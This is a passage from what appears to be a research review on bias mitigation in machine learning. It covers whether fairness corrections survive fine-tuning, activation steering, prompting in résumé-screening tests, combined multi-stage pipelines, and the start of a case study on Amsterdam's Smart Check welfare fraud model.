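A provider could instead correct a model before releasing it, so that the people who adapt it don't have to. This works only if the correction persists through fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues found an early sign that it might not. They removed gender from the word vectors of a coreference model, but training continued to adjust those vectors. The trained model was only 15% less biased than the original, and they concluded that it had relearned the gender associations.

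In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in a pre-trained language model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning. They thought it more promising for developers to choose their fine-tuning data carefully. But simple changes to how often words such as "she" and "nurse" occur together in that data had no effect on a pre-trained model.

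Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, ran similar experiments on BERT. In one task, the model predicted people's occupations from online biographies without pronouns. Baksi and colleagues measured bias by comparing the true positive rates for women and men in each occupation. Adding random noise to the pre-trained word vectors barely changed the bias after fine-tuning. The share of women among an occupation's biographies explained more of the bias than the associations BERT had before fine-tuning.

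Baksi and colleagues tried to balance the biographies by removing those of the more common gender in each occupation, but the bias stayed the same however many they removed. Removing some biographies doesn't change the wording of the rest, so the proxies for gender remained. They then deleted the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" and "she", which reduced the bias in every occupation.

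Baksi and colleagues' other task was to detect toxic comments. The pre-trained model tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, and removing every mention of terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data didn't help. The researchers think BERT had already learned from its pre-training text that "gay" often appears in insults. The same deletion did reduce the bias of a model without pre-training.

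These results don't show that every correction would disappear, because random noise isn't a fairness method. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested actual corrections by training a model to be less biased, replacing its final classification layer, and fine-tuning it on another task without further correction. They tried this on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference, and considered it promising, though they acknowledged remaining difficulties.

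A pre-trained language model's biases persist after prompting, as expected, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) found a high correlation between gender bias before and after prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extended this finding to other attributes. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender in coreference, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. Several prompts designed to reduce bias had different strengths, but none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

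*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports the most optimistic result. Its method changes the weights of a base model to reduce bias. Loading the same changes into versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned to follow instructions also reduced their bias, with only minor damage to their language abilities. The paper concludes that once a base model is unbiased, models fine-tuned from it will be essentially unbiased too. The experiment did not test this, because it applied the correction after instruction tuning. A bank that fine-tuned a corrected model on its officers' decisions could still teach it the officers' prejudices.

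### Steering image and tabular models

Steering avoids the problem of later fine-tuning because developers apply it to the finished model. In June 2025, Gupta and colleagues compared their steering method with two published methods that require retraining, FFR and group-robust training. FFR trains on both real and synthetic images. Group-robust training is an in-processing method that minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error.

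The tests measured accuracy for the group each model classified least accurately. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, models predict whether someone is blond, and they make more errors on combinations that are rare in the training data, such as blond men. In UTKFace, models identify gender from faces, and age is the source of bias. Waterbirds tests whether models classify birds by their backgrounds instead of their bodies.

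| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.5% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Steering, one direction | 76.5% | 64.8% | 79.7% |
| Steering, a different direction per layer | 84.0% | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| Synthetic images (FFR) | 69.5% | 68.9% | 67.4% |
| Group-robust training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 81.6% |

Group-robust training did best on all three datasets. Steering along one direction improved every result without retraining, and lowered average accuracy only on CelebA, by less than a percentage point. It also did better than the synthetic images on Waterbirds and UTKFace. Using a different direction at each layer was riskier. It gave steering's best result on Waterbirds but much worse results for the worst-served group in UTKFace.

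The results for the two retraining methods come from earlier papers, so differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap. For Waterbirds and UTKFace, Gupta and colleagues calculated steering directions from two different classes, and the steering figures are for the better of the two versions.

They also tested on MultiNLI, in which a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another and can wrongly treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 69.9% with steering along one direction and 77.7% with group-robust training. The improvement from steering is unclear because the reported MultiNLI baseline is identical to the one for CelebA, probably due to a copying error.

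In November 2026, Anderson and colleagues more carefully measured the drawbacks of steering. They used TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables, to predict urinary tract infections in young children and rearrests in COMPAS. They changed the race in a person's record and measured how much the predicted probability changed.

They made these altered records in two ways. One changed only race. In the other, a language model also changed any features it predicted race would affect. Anderson and colleagues calculated steering vectors from both kinds of record and tested each vector on both datasets. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

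| Source of the steering vector | Effect of race, infections | Accuracy, infections | Effect of race, COMPAS | Accuracy, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, only race changed | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, only race changed | −12.5 | −1.0 | +16.5 | −2.5 |
| Infections, other features changed too | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, other features changed too | −8.8 | 0 | −4.6 | −0.6 |

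Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, the effect fell slightly at low strengths and then rose sharply. Accuracy fell significantly in three cases, by 2.0 to 5.5 points. The losses of 1.0, 2.5 and 0.6 points are within the margin of error. The upper and lower halves of the table aren't directly comparable because they use different sets of altered records, one of which has only 271 pairs.

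The reductions came mainly from a smaller direct effect of race. In several cases, the indirect effect through other features stayed the same or rose slightly, so steering left much of the bias from proxies for race in place. Anderson and colleagues report equalized odds only for the original models, so it is unclear whether steering narrowed the gap in error rates between groups.

### Prompts in a realistic hiring test

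Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction could almost eliminate race and gender bias when language models screened job applications. Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) tested whether this held in more realistic conditions. They gave models the same résumés with names that signalled different races and genders, and compared how often the models chose each version for an interview. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

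The warnings worked when the job description was simple. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

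When Karvonen and Marks replaced candidates' names with membership of a college's alumni network, the models still treated candidates from historically Black colleges differently. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications and didn't reveal the bias.

For the open models, whose activations they could edit, Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender by comparing average activations. But deleting these directions completely left some models unable to give valid answers. They instead moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

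x′ = x − (u · x − b)u,

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint along it. In the earlier steering example, deleting the direction turned (3, 4) and (5, 4) into (0, 4), which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If those are the two groups' averages, moving them to the midpoint turns both into (4, 4).

This edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1 point, including in the college experiment. The correction worked on real résumés even though Karvonen and Marks had calculated the directions from short synthetic texts. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral and by 1% to 3.7% for Gemma-3.

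Editing the activations worked much better than prompting in this comparison, but an employer that uses a commercial model through an ordinary text interface can't edit them. Equal interview rates for identical résumés also don't show that the model picks good candidates.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on one scale

These methods are hard to compare across studies because researchers use different tests. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark for four prompting methods and four training methods, but it doesn't cover steering. *C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, training and steering on a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

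In two of their tests, BBQ and UnQover, the model gets questions that the text doesn't contain enough information to answer. For example, the text might mention two people and the question might be which one was bad at maths. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score adds up the differences between each group's error rates and the overall rates, so lower is better. The table shows two of the training methods. BiasDPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and FR adds a fairness term to that kind of training.

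| | BBQ accuracy | BBQ bias | UnQover accuracy | UnQover bias | StereoSet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.4% | 4.8 | 13.2% | 15.7 | 60.1% |
| Prompting (CAL) | 45.6% | 3.8 | 23.6% | 10.0 | 58.5% |
| Steering (FairSteer) | 48.7% | 3.5 | 26.4% | 9.8 | 59.2% |
| Training (BiasDPO) | 57.6% | 9.1 | 18.4% | 20.2 | 47.1% |
| Training (FR) | 88.6% | 7.9 | 91.9% | 10.5 | 47.6% |

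On BBQ, prompting and steering spread errors more evenly across groups, but the model made more of them. FR produced far fewer errors but spread them less evenly. Steering had the best bias score and FR had the best accuracy, so the choice of method depends on which measure a developer uses.

FR's success also didn't carry over to unfamiliar tests. Feng and colleagues drew their training examples from the same sources as BBQ and UnQover. On StereoSet, which wasn't one of those sources, FR lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points compared with no correction, while steering lowered it by less than a point.

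In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with two kinds of internal edit for reducing stereotypes about nationalities. They first trained a new artificial word to stand for an imaginary country whose people have a stereotypical trait, such as always being late, which made the stereotype easier to locate in the model. They then either calculated a steering vector or switched off the attention heads (components that move information between words) most responsible for the stereotype.

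A separate language model rated the stereotypes in each answer from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). When its ratings for two answers differed and human judges also saw a difference, the model and the judges agreed 88% of the time on which answer was more stereotyped. The averages over five models are as follows.

| | Stereotypes used to design the edits | Other stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 0.42 |
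| Instruction to avoid stereotypes | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Instruction that also asks for an explanation | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Asking the model to revise its answer | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Steering with FairSteer | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| BiasGym steering | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| BiasGym with attention heads switched off | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Prompting did better than FairSteer on the first set of stereotypes and much worse on the second. Asking a model to revise its answer gave worse results on the second set than no correction. BiasGym's edits did well on both, but Islam and colleagues used them together with the explanation prompt, so the edits alone didn't produce the full improvement.

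Steering left MMLU scores unchanged, while switching off attention heads lowered them by up to 5 points. Steering doesn't involve retraining, but it can require a lot of preparation. For example, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 7,000 pairs of sentences to find a direction for dialect and another 1,200 sentences to choose the layers.

### Whether bias tests predict behaviour

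Many of these results rely on tests of which words a model associates with which people. The usual objection is that these associations may not affect what the model does in practice. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared bias in word vectors with bias in practical tasks across hundreds of models. It found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages.

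Newer models have the same problem. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, gave seven chatbot-style models three standard tests of gender and occupation bias. They also had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The standard tests didn't predict how biased this writing would be.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) offers the explanation that a model can have an association without using it when legitimate evidence is stronger. For example, a model that associates surgeons with men might still judge a female surgeon on her record.

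Sivakumar and colleagues found high correlations between a model's bias before and after prompting, but apparently on similar tasks. Their results are therefore compatible with the point above, since a test can predict bias on much the same task without predicting it on a different one.

The objection most weakens Lu and colleagues' results on template sentences and Parihar and colleagues' StereoSet scores, which are also the most favourable evidence for augmentation on text. It matters less for the experiments on occupations, faces and résumés, because those measured the model's decisions. But tests of decisions can also mislead, as Karvonen and Marks's simple hiring test did before they added details about the employer.

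A correction based on a wrong prediction could also do harm. A developer who saw that a model associated men with high-status jobs might add a steering vector that favoured women. That would have widened the gap in Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, where the models already favoured women. Moving activations to the midpoint is safer because the developer doesn't have to guess which group the model will favour.

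## Experiments that combine methods from several stages

A developer can combine methods from several stages. For example, a bank could reweigh its records, train on them with a fairness constraint and then set a separate threshold for each group. Researchers have rarely tested such combinations. A survey, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), found 70 publications that used more than one fairness method together. In 47 of them the methods came from different stages, and only three covered all three stages.

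In a large comparison from the same year, *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), the best method was Fairway, a combination that changes both the data and the training. But it beat the others in only 30% of the scenarios, and no method had the best trade-off in all of them.

### Fifty combinations on four datasets

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested combinations more systematically. They took two pre-processing, four in-processing and three post-processing methods from AIF360 and ran each one alone, then ran all 50 combinations with at most one method per stage. Every pipeline used logistic regression and each method's default settings. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. Neither pre-processing method adds examples, so the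 experiment doesn't test augmentation.

Using two methods instead of one generally narrowed the gaps between groups, but adding a third brought no further overall benefit. On fairness measures, two methods did better than one in more than half of the comparisons, while three did better than two in exactly half. Three methods had worse accuracy or a worse F1 score than two in 75% of comparisons. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the people who should get a favourable prediction and gives few such predictions to anyone else.

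| | No method | Three methods |
|---|---|---|
| Group gaps under one percentage point | 2% | 12% |
| F1 score, favoured group | 69% | 61% |
| F1 score, other group | 63% | 49% |

F1 fell more for the group that the methods were meant to help, and the difference between the groups doubled from 6 points to 12. Accuracy fell about equally in both groups, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. F1 probably fell more for the disadvantaged group because the pipelines gave favourable predictions to 44% of its members instead of 34%, and many of the additional predictions were wrong.

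Adding the third method also produced more favourable predictions overall. Their share of all predictions rose by 1 percentage point with one method, 2 with two and 7 with three. An employer with a fixed number of jobs couldn't use such a pipeline without changing it.

Many pipelines closed gaps by levelling down, which means making results worse for one or both groups. On the Adult dataset, Ghai and colleagues looked at 13 single methods and combinations that had narrowed the difference between men's and women's false negative rates. Only three missed fewer high earners of both sexes. The other ten missed more high-earning men, more high-earning women, or both.

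### One component changed

Two of the combinations differed only in their last step. Both began with Optimized Preprocessing, which alters the records to weaken the link between group and label, and then trained with GerryFair, a game between a learner and an auditor. The one that ended with reject-option classification appeared in the lists of the ten best pipelines more often than any other, while the one that ended with the equalized-odds correction appeared most often in the lists of the ten worst.

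The individual rankings are less dramatic. Ghai and colleagues listed only the top and bottom ten of 60 pipelines, so we know only that the rest ranked between 11th and 50th.

| Rank out of 60 | Ending with reject-option | Ending with equalized-odds correction |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 5 | 1 |
| Gap in false negative rates | 6 | 1 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 2 | 5 |
| Gap in accuracy | 57 | 11–50 |
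| Same decision for similar people | 1 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 11–50 | 56 |

The combination ranked worst overall scored best of all on two of the most common fairness measures, so a bank that cared only about demographic parity would have picked it. It did badly on accuracy and on treating similar people alike, probably because the equalized-odds correction changes some decisions at random.

Ghai and colleagues also point out that a combination, or no method, came first on every measure. This is weaker evidence for combining methods than it seems, because 50 of the 60 pipelines were combinations. If the rankings were random, combinations would fill 83% of the top-ten places on average. On the eight fairness measures in the rankings, they filled 69 of the 80 places, or 86%.

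However, they filled all 30 places for gaps in approval rates, false negative rates and false positive rates, which is harder to attribute to chance. Pipelines that include Optimized Preprocessing hold 18 of those 30 places, but its averages may cover only three datasets because it had trouble running on the marketing data.

Another argument for combining methods is based on the correlation between F1 score and the gap in approval rates. Without any method, the correlation was 0.68, so higher F1 scores tended to come with wider gaps. With three methods it was −0.06, which Ghai and colleagues interpret as a weaker trade-off. But the first figure comes from one model on four datasets with three random splits each. It mostly shows that the datasets with high F1 scores also had wide gaps, rather than how much F1 a developer would lose by narrowing a gap.

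### When the second correction goes too far

Nagireddy, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning*, recorded the gap between groups after each step of a pipeline, which makes it easier to see what each further method adds. They ran nine pipelines on seven datasets and reported mainly on gradient boosting. They measured the gap as the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the favoured group's, so 1 means equal rates and anything above 1 means the bias has reversed.

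| Ratio at the start | Ratio after pre-processing | Usual effect of another method |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | Still below 0.8 | Only reject-option classification helped |
| Below 0.6 | Close to 1 | Often reversed the bias |
| Above 0.6 | Usually improved | Little change |

In the first row, neither version of Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training improved on reweighing, and neither did ThresholdOptimizer. On the marketing data they made the ratio slightly worse. Reject-option classification raised the ratio every time, with or without constrained training between it and reweighing.

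Pipelines without pre-processing were less predictable. Constrained training followed by reject-option classification helped on Adult, German Credit and a set of US mortgage applications, but it overcorrected badly on the marketing data and on a survey of bank accounts in Africa.

The loan example shows how combining two sensible corrections can correct too much. Suppose the bank's model sees each applicant's group and estimates every probability exactly. Training on the reweighed records multiplies the odds for every applicant in B by the ratio of that group's two weights, 1.6/0.743 or 2.15. In A, the ratio is 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. An applicant from B with a real probability of 0.32 now gets a score of 0.5.

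The bank then adds reject-option classification with a band from 0.4 to 0.6. The table converts each rule back into the real probability an applicant needs for approval.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reject-option classification | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reweighing | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.24 |

If reweighing alone had equalized the approval rates, the second step would open a gap in the other direction. The bank can avoid this by measuring the gap that remains after the first step and choosing the band to fit, or using no band if no gap remains. Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure includes this safeguard because its correction depends on gaps measured on fresh data.

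Nagireddy and colleagues give an example of corrections accumulating in a model. They used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, on the record of one Black defendant in COMPAS. In the original model, race slightly raised the predicted chance of rearrest. After reweighing, race lowered that chance, and each further method strengthened this effect, even though reweighing alone had already made the overall rates nearly equal. The explanations also became less faithful to the model as more methods were added, which makes it harder for a bank that combines many methods to explain its decisions accurately.

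### When a later step cancels an earlier one

Now suppose the bank follows reweighing with thresholds chosen from scratch to reach a given gap. Reweighing multiplied everyone's odds in a group by the same factor, so it didn't change the order of the applicants within either group. Because the bank approves applicants from the top of each group's list, it approves exactly the people it would have approved without reweighing. Unprocessing relies on the same fact to remove a fairness method's effect from a model.

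So if thresholds are set last, an earlier method can help only by ranking people within a group more accurately. More varied training data or a constraint that pushes a limited model towards better features might improve that ranking, but merely favouring one group during training won't.

This may explain the results of Zhang and colleagues, who combined the two versions of OptFair in 2026. They trained with the in-processing version until the gap fell below a preset level, such as 10 or 5 points for demographic parity, and then switched to the post-processing version. The data came from Brazilian school exams and US census incomes, and each task had at least four possible outcomes. The combination did slightly better than either version alone in some cases, but its trade-off between accuracy and fairness generally fell between those of the two versions.

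Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that training corrects the model's internal representation while post-processing adjusts only its outputs. That difference would seem to be a reason for the two to work well together, though. A simpler explanation is that both versions are designed to reach the same frontier, so the second has little left to correct. The experiment is more informative than most because it compares trade-off curves instead of single settings. But two methods built from the same theory to enforce the same condition are among the least likely to complement each other.

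Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from similar evidence in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*. They used naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and mixed a model trained on everyone with models trained on each group, then set a threshold for each group. They report that the two steps together reduced bias substantially more than either alone, but their figures for thresholds alone and for both steps together don't support this.

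| | Adult | COMPAS | Framingham heart data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, thresholds alone | 71.6% | 77.0% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, both | 71.4% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Approval gap, thresholds alone | 0.0 points | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Approval gap, both | 0.0 points | 8.5 points | 0.1 points |
| True positive gap, thresholds alone | 22.5 points | 34.5 points | 5.6 points |
| True positive gap, both | 21.7 points | 22.6 points | 5.3 points |

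On two of the datasets, the thresholds produced nearly all of the improvement. On COMPAS, blending raised accuracy and narrowed the gap in true positive rates, but widened the gap in approval rates. The COMPAS accuracies are also far above the 65% or so that other studies reach. Arthur and colleagues used a resampling tool that deletes hard-to-classify records, and it may have deleted them from the test set too.

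A later step can also make a model less fair when its goal differs from that of an earlier step. Calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method that Ghai and colleagues tested, is meant to narrow gaps in error rates while keeping scores meaningful as probabilities. When it followed Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training, the pipeline ranked 55th out of 60 on the gap in false negative rates, below both constrained training alone and no method at all. Nagireddy and colleagues, who saw the same correction fail often, advise developers to use compatible fairness conditions at every step in a pipeline.

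Counterfactual augmentation conflicts with group-specific thresholds applied afterward. The swapped records train a model to ignore an applicant's group, and the separate thresholds then make the decision depend on it. The pipeline might satisfy demographic parity, but it would fail a test that changes an applicant's group and checks whether the decision stays the same.

### Augmentation and a second source of bias

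The clearest case of two methods complementing each other comes from coreference resolution. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) identified two sources of gender bias in systems that match pronouns to people. In the training text, over 80% of the people referred to as "he" or "she" were men. The systems also relied on biased outside resources. A neural system used word vectors learned from other text, and an older one used lists of how often each noun phrase appears in male and female contexts.

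Swapping gendered words in the training text can't correct resources that others built from different text, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the word vectors with versions stripped of gender associations and balanced the counts in the lists. They tested the systems on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. The table gives the difference in F1 between sentences that match occupational stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Type 1 sentences require knowledge of the world, while grammar is enough to solve type 2.

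| Difference in F1 (points) | Neural, type 1 | Neural, type 2 | Older system, type 1 | Older system, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 26.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 15.7 |
| Names hidden | 21.3 | 16.1 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Names hidden, augmentation | 5.9 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Names hidden, corrected resource | 7.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Names hidden, both | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

On type 1 sentences, each correction alone left the neural system with a gap of 6 to 8 points, and together they left a gap of 1 point. The combination was less necessary elsewhere. Correcting the lists helped the older system more than augmentation did, and on type 1 sentences it worked slightly better alone than with augmentation.

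On a separate set of test sentences, the combination left no gap above 2.1 points in either system, and no remaining gap was statistically significant. Scores on ordinary text fell by less than a point. The neural system did worse than before on stereotypical sentences and better on the others, as one would expect if it had stopped relying on stereotypes.

Zhao and colleagues describe the word vectors as a fixed resource, which may be why the correction to them lasted when the one in Lu and colleagues' model did not. WinoBias has the usual weakness of template tests, and these systems are now very old. Zhao and colleagues also made both of their corrections before training, so the benefit came from treating two sources of bias, not from intervening at two stages.

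Combining methods helps less when they all address the same source of bias. *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) applied three pre-processing methods to separate copies of a dataset and combined the resulting models. In most cases, the combination was no better than the individual methods. It was also consistently less accurate than the two methods that hadn't reduced accuracy on their own.

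### Mixup and calibration

Augmentation can also help a later stage that needs its own data. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* tests this with multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual rates in every group and at every level of probability. For example, of the disabled people to whom a model gives a 60% to 70% chance of having a job, 60% to 70% should have one. A post-processing algorithm measures the errors on separate records and adjusts the predictions. In this experiment, those records took up a quarter of the training data, a serious loss for small groups.

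The experiment used census data on employment and income from ten US states over four years, with up to 81 overlapping groups defined by race and disability. It was originally meant to test whether Fair Mixup could replace or support the post-processing. All four versions of Fair Mixup did worse than ordinary training in nine of the ten settings, apparently because they balanced each training batch by group. Plain Mixup worked better, so the study combined it with post-processing instead.

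Each score below is the average of two percentages: the change in balanced accuracy and the reduction in the worst group's calibration error. Higher is better, and ordinary training scores zero.

| Groups included | Mixup | Post-processing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, all groups | 2.9 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| Employment, larger groups | 3.1 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
| Employment, smaller groups | 2.6 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
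| Employment, disabled people and rarest race | 2.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Employment, disabled people only | −23.2 | −15.3 | −29.3 |
| Income, all groups | 1.2 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| Income, larger groups | 1.3 | 10.0 | 14.2 |
| Income, smaller groups | 3.1 | −6.6 | −2.2 |
| Income, disabled people and rarest race | 1.6 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Income, disabled people only | 3.2 | −17.8 | −11.4 |

Combining mixup with post-processing beat either method alone in six settings, and in two of those the gain was clearly larger than the sum of the separate gains. Mixup may have made up for some of the data that post-processing removed. The combination also did harm wherever post-processing did. When disabled people were the only group, each method alone made employment predictions worse, and the combination made them worse still.

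This is the best evidence here that augmentation and a later-stage method can work together on tabular data, because it reports each part alone and both together on 80 datasets. But it covers only calibration, and a model can be well calibrated in every group and still approve the groups at very different rates. Plain Mixup also ignores group membership, so the benefit came from a general method for improving training rather than from augmentation aimed at bias.

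### Augmentation with fine-tuning and prompts

In *Toward Unified Data and Algorithm Fairness via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues combined augmentation with repairs to an already biased image model. They altered images so that the model's internal features revealed less about the protected attribute. They then identified the weights that seemed to cause the bias, reset them and fine-tuned the model on the altered images.

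In the main test, the model identified objects in small photographs. For half of the object types, 95% of the training photos were in colour, and for the other half 95% were in black and white. The original model was 89.2% accurate, compared with 95.4% for a model trained on clean data. Augmentation followed by fine-tuning raised the original model's accuracy to 92.6% and cut its bias score from 0.080 to 0.009. Alternating between the two steps gave an accuracy of 93.5% and a bias score of 0.014, although the difference in accuracy between the two approaches is within the spread between runs. These figures don't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the fine-tuning.

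When Wang and colleagues added balancing to adversarial training in their experiment on photographs, bias amplification fell further, but so did accuracy.

For language models, Islam and colleagues found that combining a prompt with an activation edit worked better than the prompt alone, but both corrections are applied at inference, so the result provides little evidence about augmentation. Augmentation could plausibly be paired with an activation edit, since the two would target different sources of bias. Fine-tuning on swapped text could weaken the biased associations the model learns from the new data, and an activation edit could then reduce those left over from pre-training.

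### A better method or just better tuning?

A second method can appear to help only because the first one had the wrong settings. In *End-To-End Bias Mitigation*, Feldman and Peake (2021) trained a neural network on the Adult dataset with one method from each stage, kept the same settings throughout, and averaged the results over 100 runs. A negative gap in the table means women did worse than men.

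| | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 83.2% | −19.4 points | −28.8 points |
| Feature repair | 83.1% | −20.6 points | −30.4 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.2% | −2.2 points | +10.4 points |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 77.8% | −0.6 points | +15.3 points |
| Adversarial and calibrated | 81.1% | −2.7 points | +7.9 points |
| All three | 81.1% | −3.0 points | +7.9 points |

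Feldman and Peake count a model as fair if every gap is below 10 points. No single method met this threshold, but all three together did, which they take as support for intervening at every stage. However, adversarial debiasing alone missed the threshold by only 0.4 points, and it had overcorrected, turning a 29-point disadvantage for women into a 10-point advantage.

The combinations moved both gaps slightly back towards those of the original model. A slightly weaker adversary might have done the same without a second or third method. The study didn't vary the adversary's strength, so its results can't show whether combining methods was any better than weakening the adversary. On its own, feature repair made every figure slightly worse, and in the full pipeline it changed almost nothing.

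The same problem affects Ghai and colleagues' results. A single method at default settings may still leave a large gap. In that case, adding a second method increases the amount of correction, and the fair comparison would be with a single method at a stronger setting. *An Empirical Study of Modular Bias Mitigators and Ensembles* (2022), which tested fairness methods together with groups of models on 13 datasets, found that the benefits depended on choosing the settings properly. Searching through many pipelines adds to the problem, because the best of 50 combinations is more likely to owe its result to luck than the best of nine single methods.

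Tuning can't explain every result, because strengthening the augmentation would not have corrected the word vectors in Zhao and colleagues' neural system. Tuning is most plausible as an explanation when all the methods in a pipeline change the same gap in the same direction, as they mostly do on Adult and COMPAS.

### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would compare eight pipelines, one for each combination of augmentation, constrained training and group thresholds, including a pipeline that uses none of them.

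1. Every pipeline starts from the same kinds of model and gets the same number of training runs, say 200. A combination has to divide its runs among the settings of all its parts.
2. The researchers fix the permitted gaps in advance, for example 0, 2, 5 and 10 points. For each pipeline and each gap, they use a validation set to pick the most accurate version that stays within the limit.
3. Each step adapts to the output of the one before it, using records that the earlier step hasn't seen. A second version keeps the settings that worked best for each method alone, to measure how much double correction costs.
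4. Pipelines that use an applicant's group at decision time compete only with others that do. Otherwise the thresholds would have an advantage that has nothing to do with combining methods.
5. The final test reports accuracy and error rates for each group, so that levelling down is visible.

The test sets would have to be large. If the true positive rate is about 80%, measuring a gap to within one percentage point takes roughly 12,000 people with the favourable label in each group. The largest census datasets are big enough, but German Credit, which left Ghai and colleagues with 300 people for each test, is too small.

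The researchers should also plant known biases in the training data, as in the controlled experiments, and keep correct labels for the test. One version would have too few people from one group, another would have wrong labels, a third would have a misleading cue, and a fourth would have all three. If methods complement each other because they treat different sources of bias, the combined pipelines should be more accurate than single methods at the same gap mainly on the fourth version. If they are no more accurate there than a single method given the same number of runs, developers would do better to tune one method.

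## Deployed systems and surveys of developers

Laboratory studies usually test a model on records from the same source as its training data. A deployed model is used on new applicants, and correcting it can have drawbacks that benchmarks don't measure. Few organisations have published results from correcting models in real use. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* followed four years of investigations into welfare fraud algorithms in five European countries. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam had tested its model and tried to correct it, and it gave the reporters the code.

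The other cases here are image generators and Meta's advertising system. None includes a comparison of augmentation alone with a combination of methods, so they are only indirect evidence on the two main questions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city built a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

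The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training records had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that this label was partly subjective.

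A positive decision here means that an applicant is flagged, so a false positive harms the applicant. The city chose to equalize the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in each group. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
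| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
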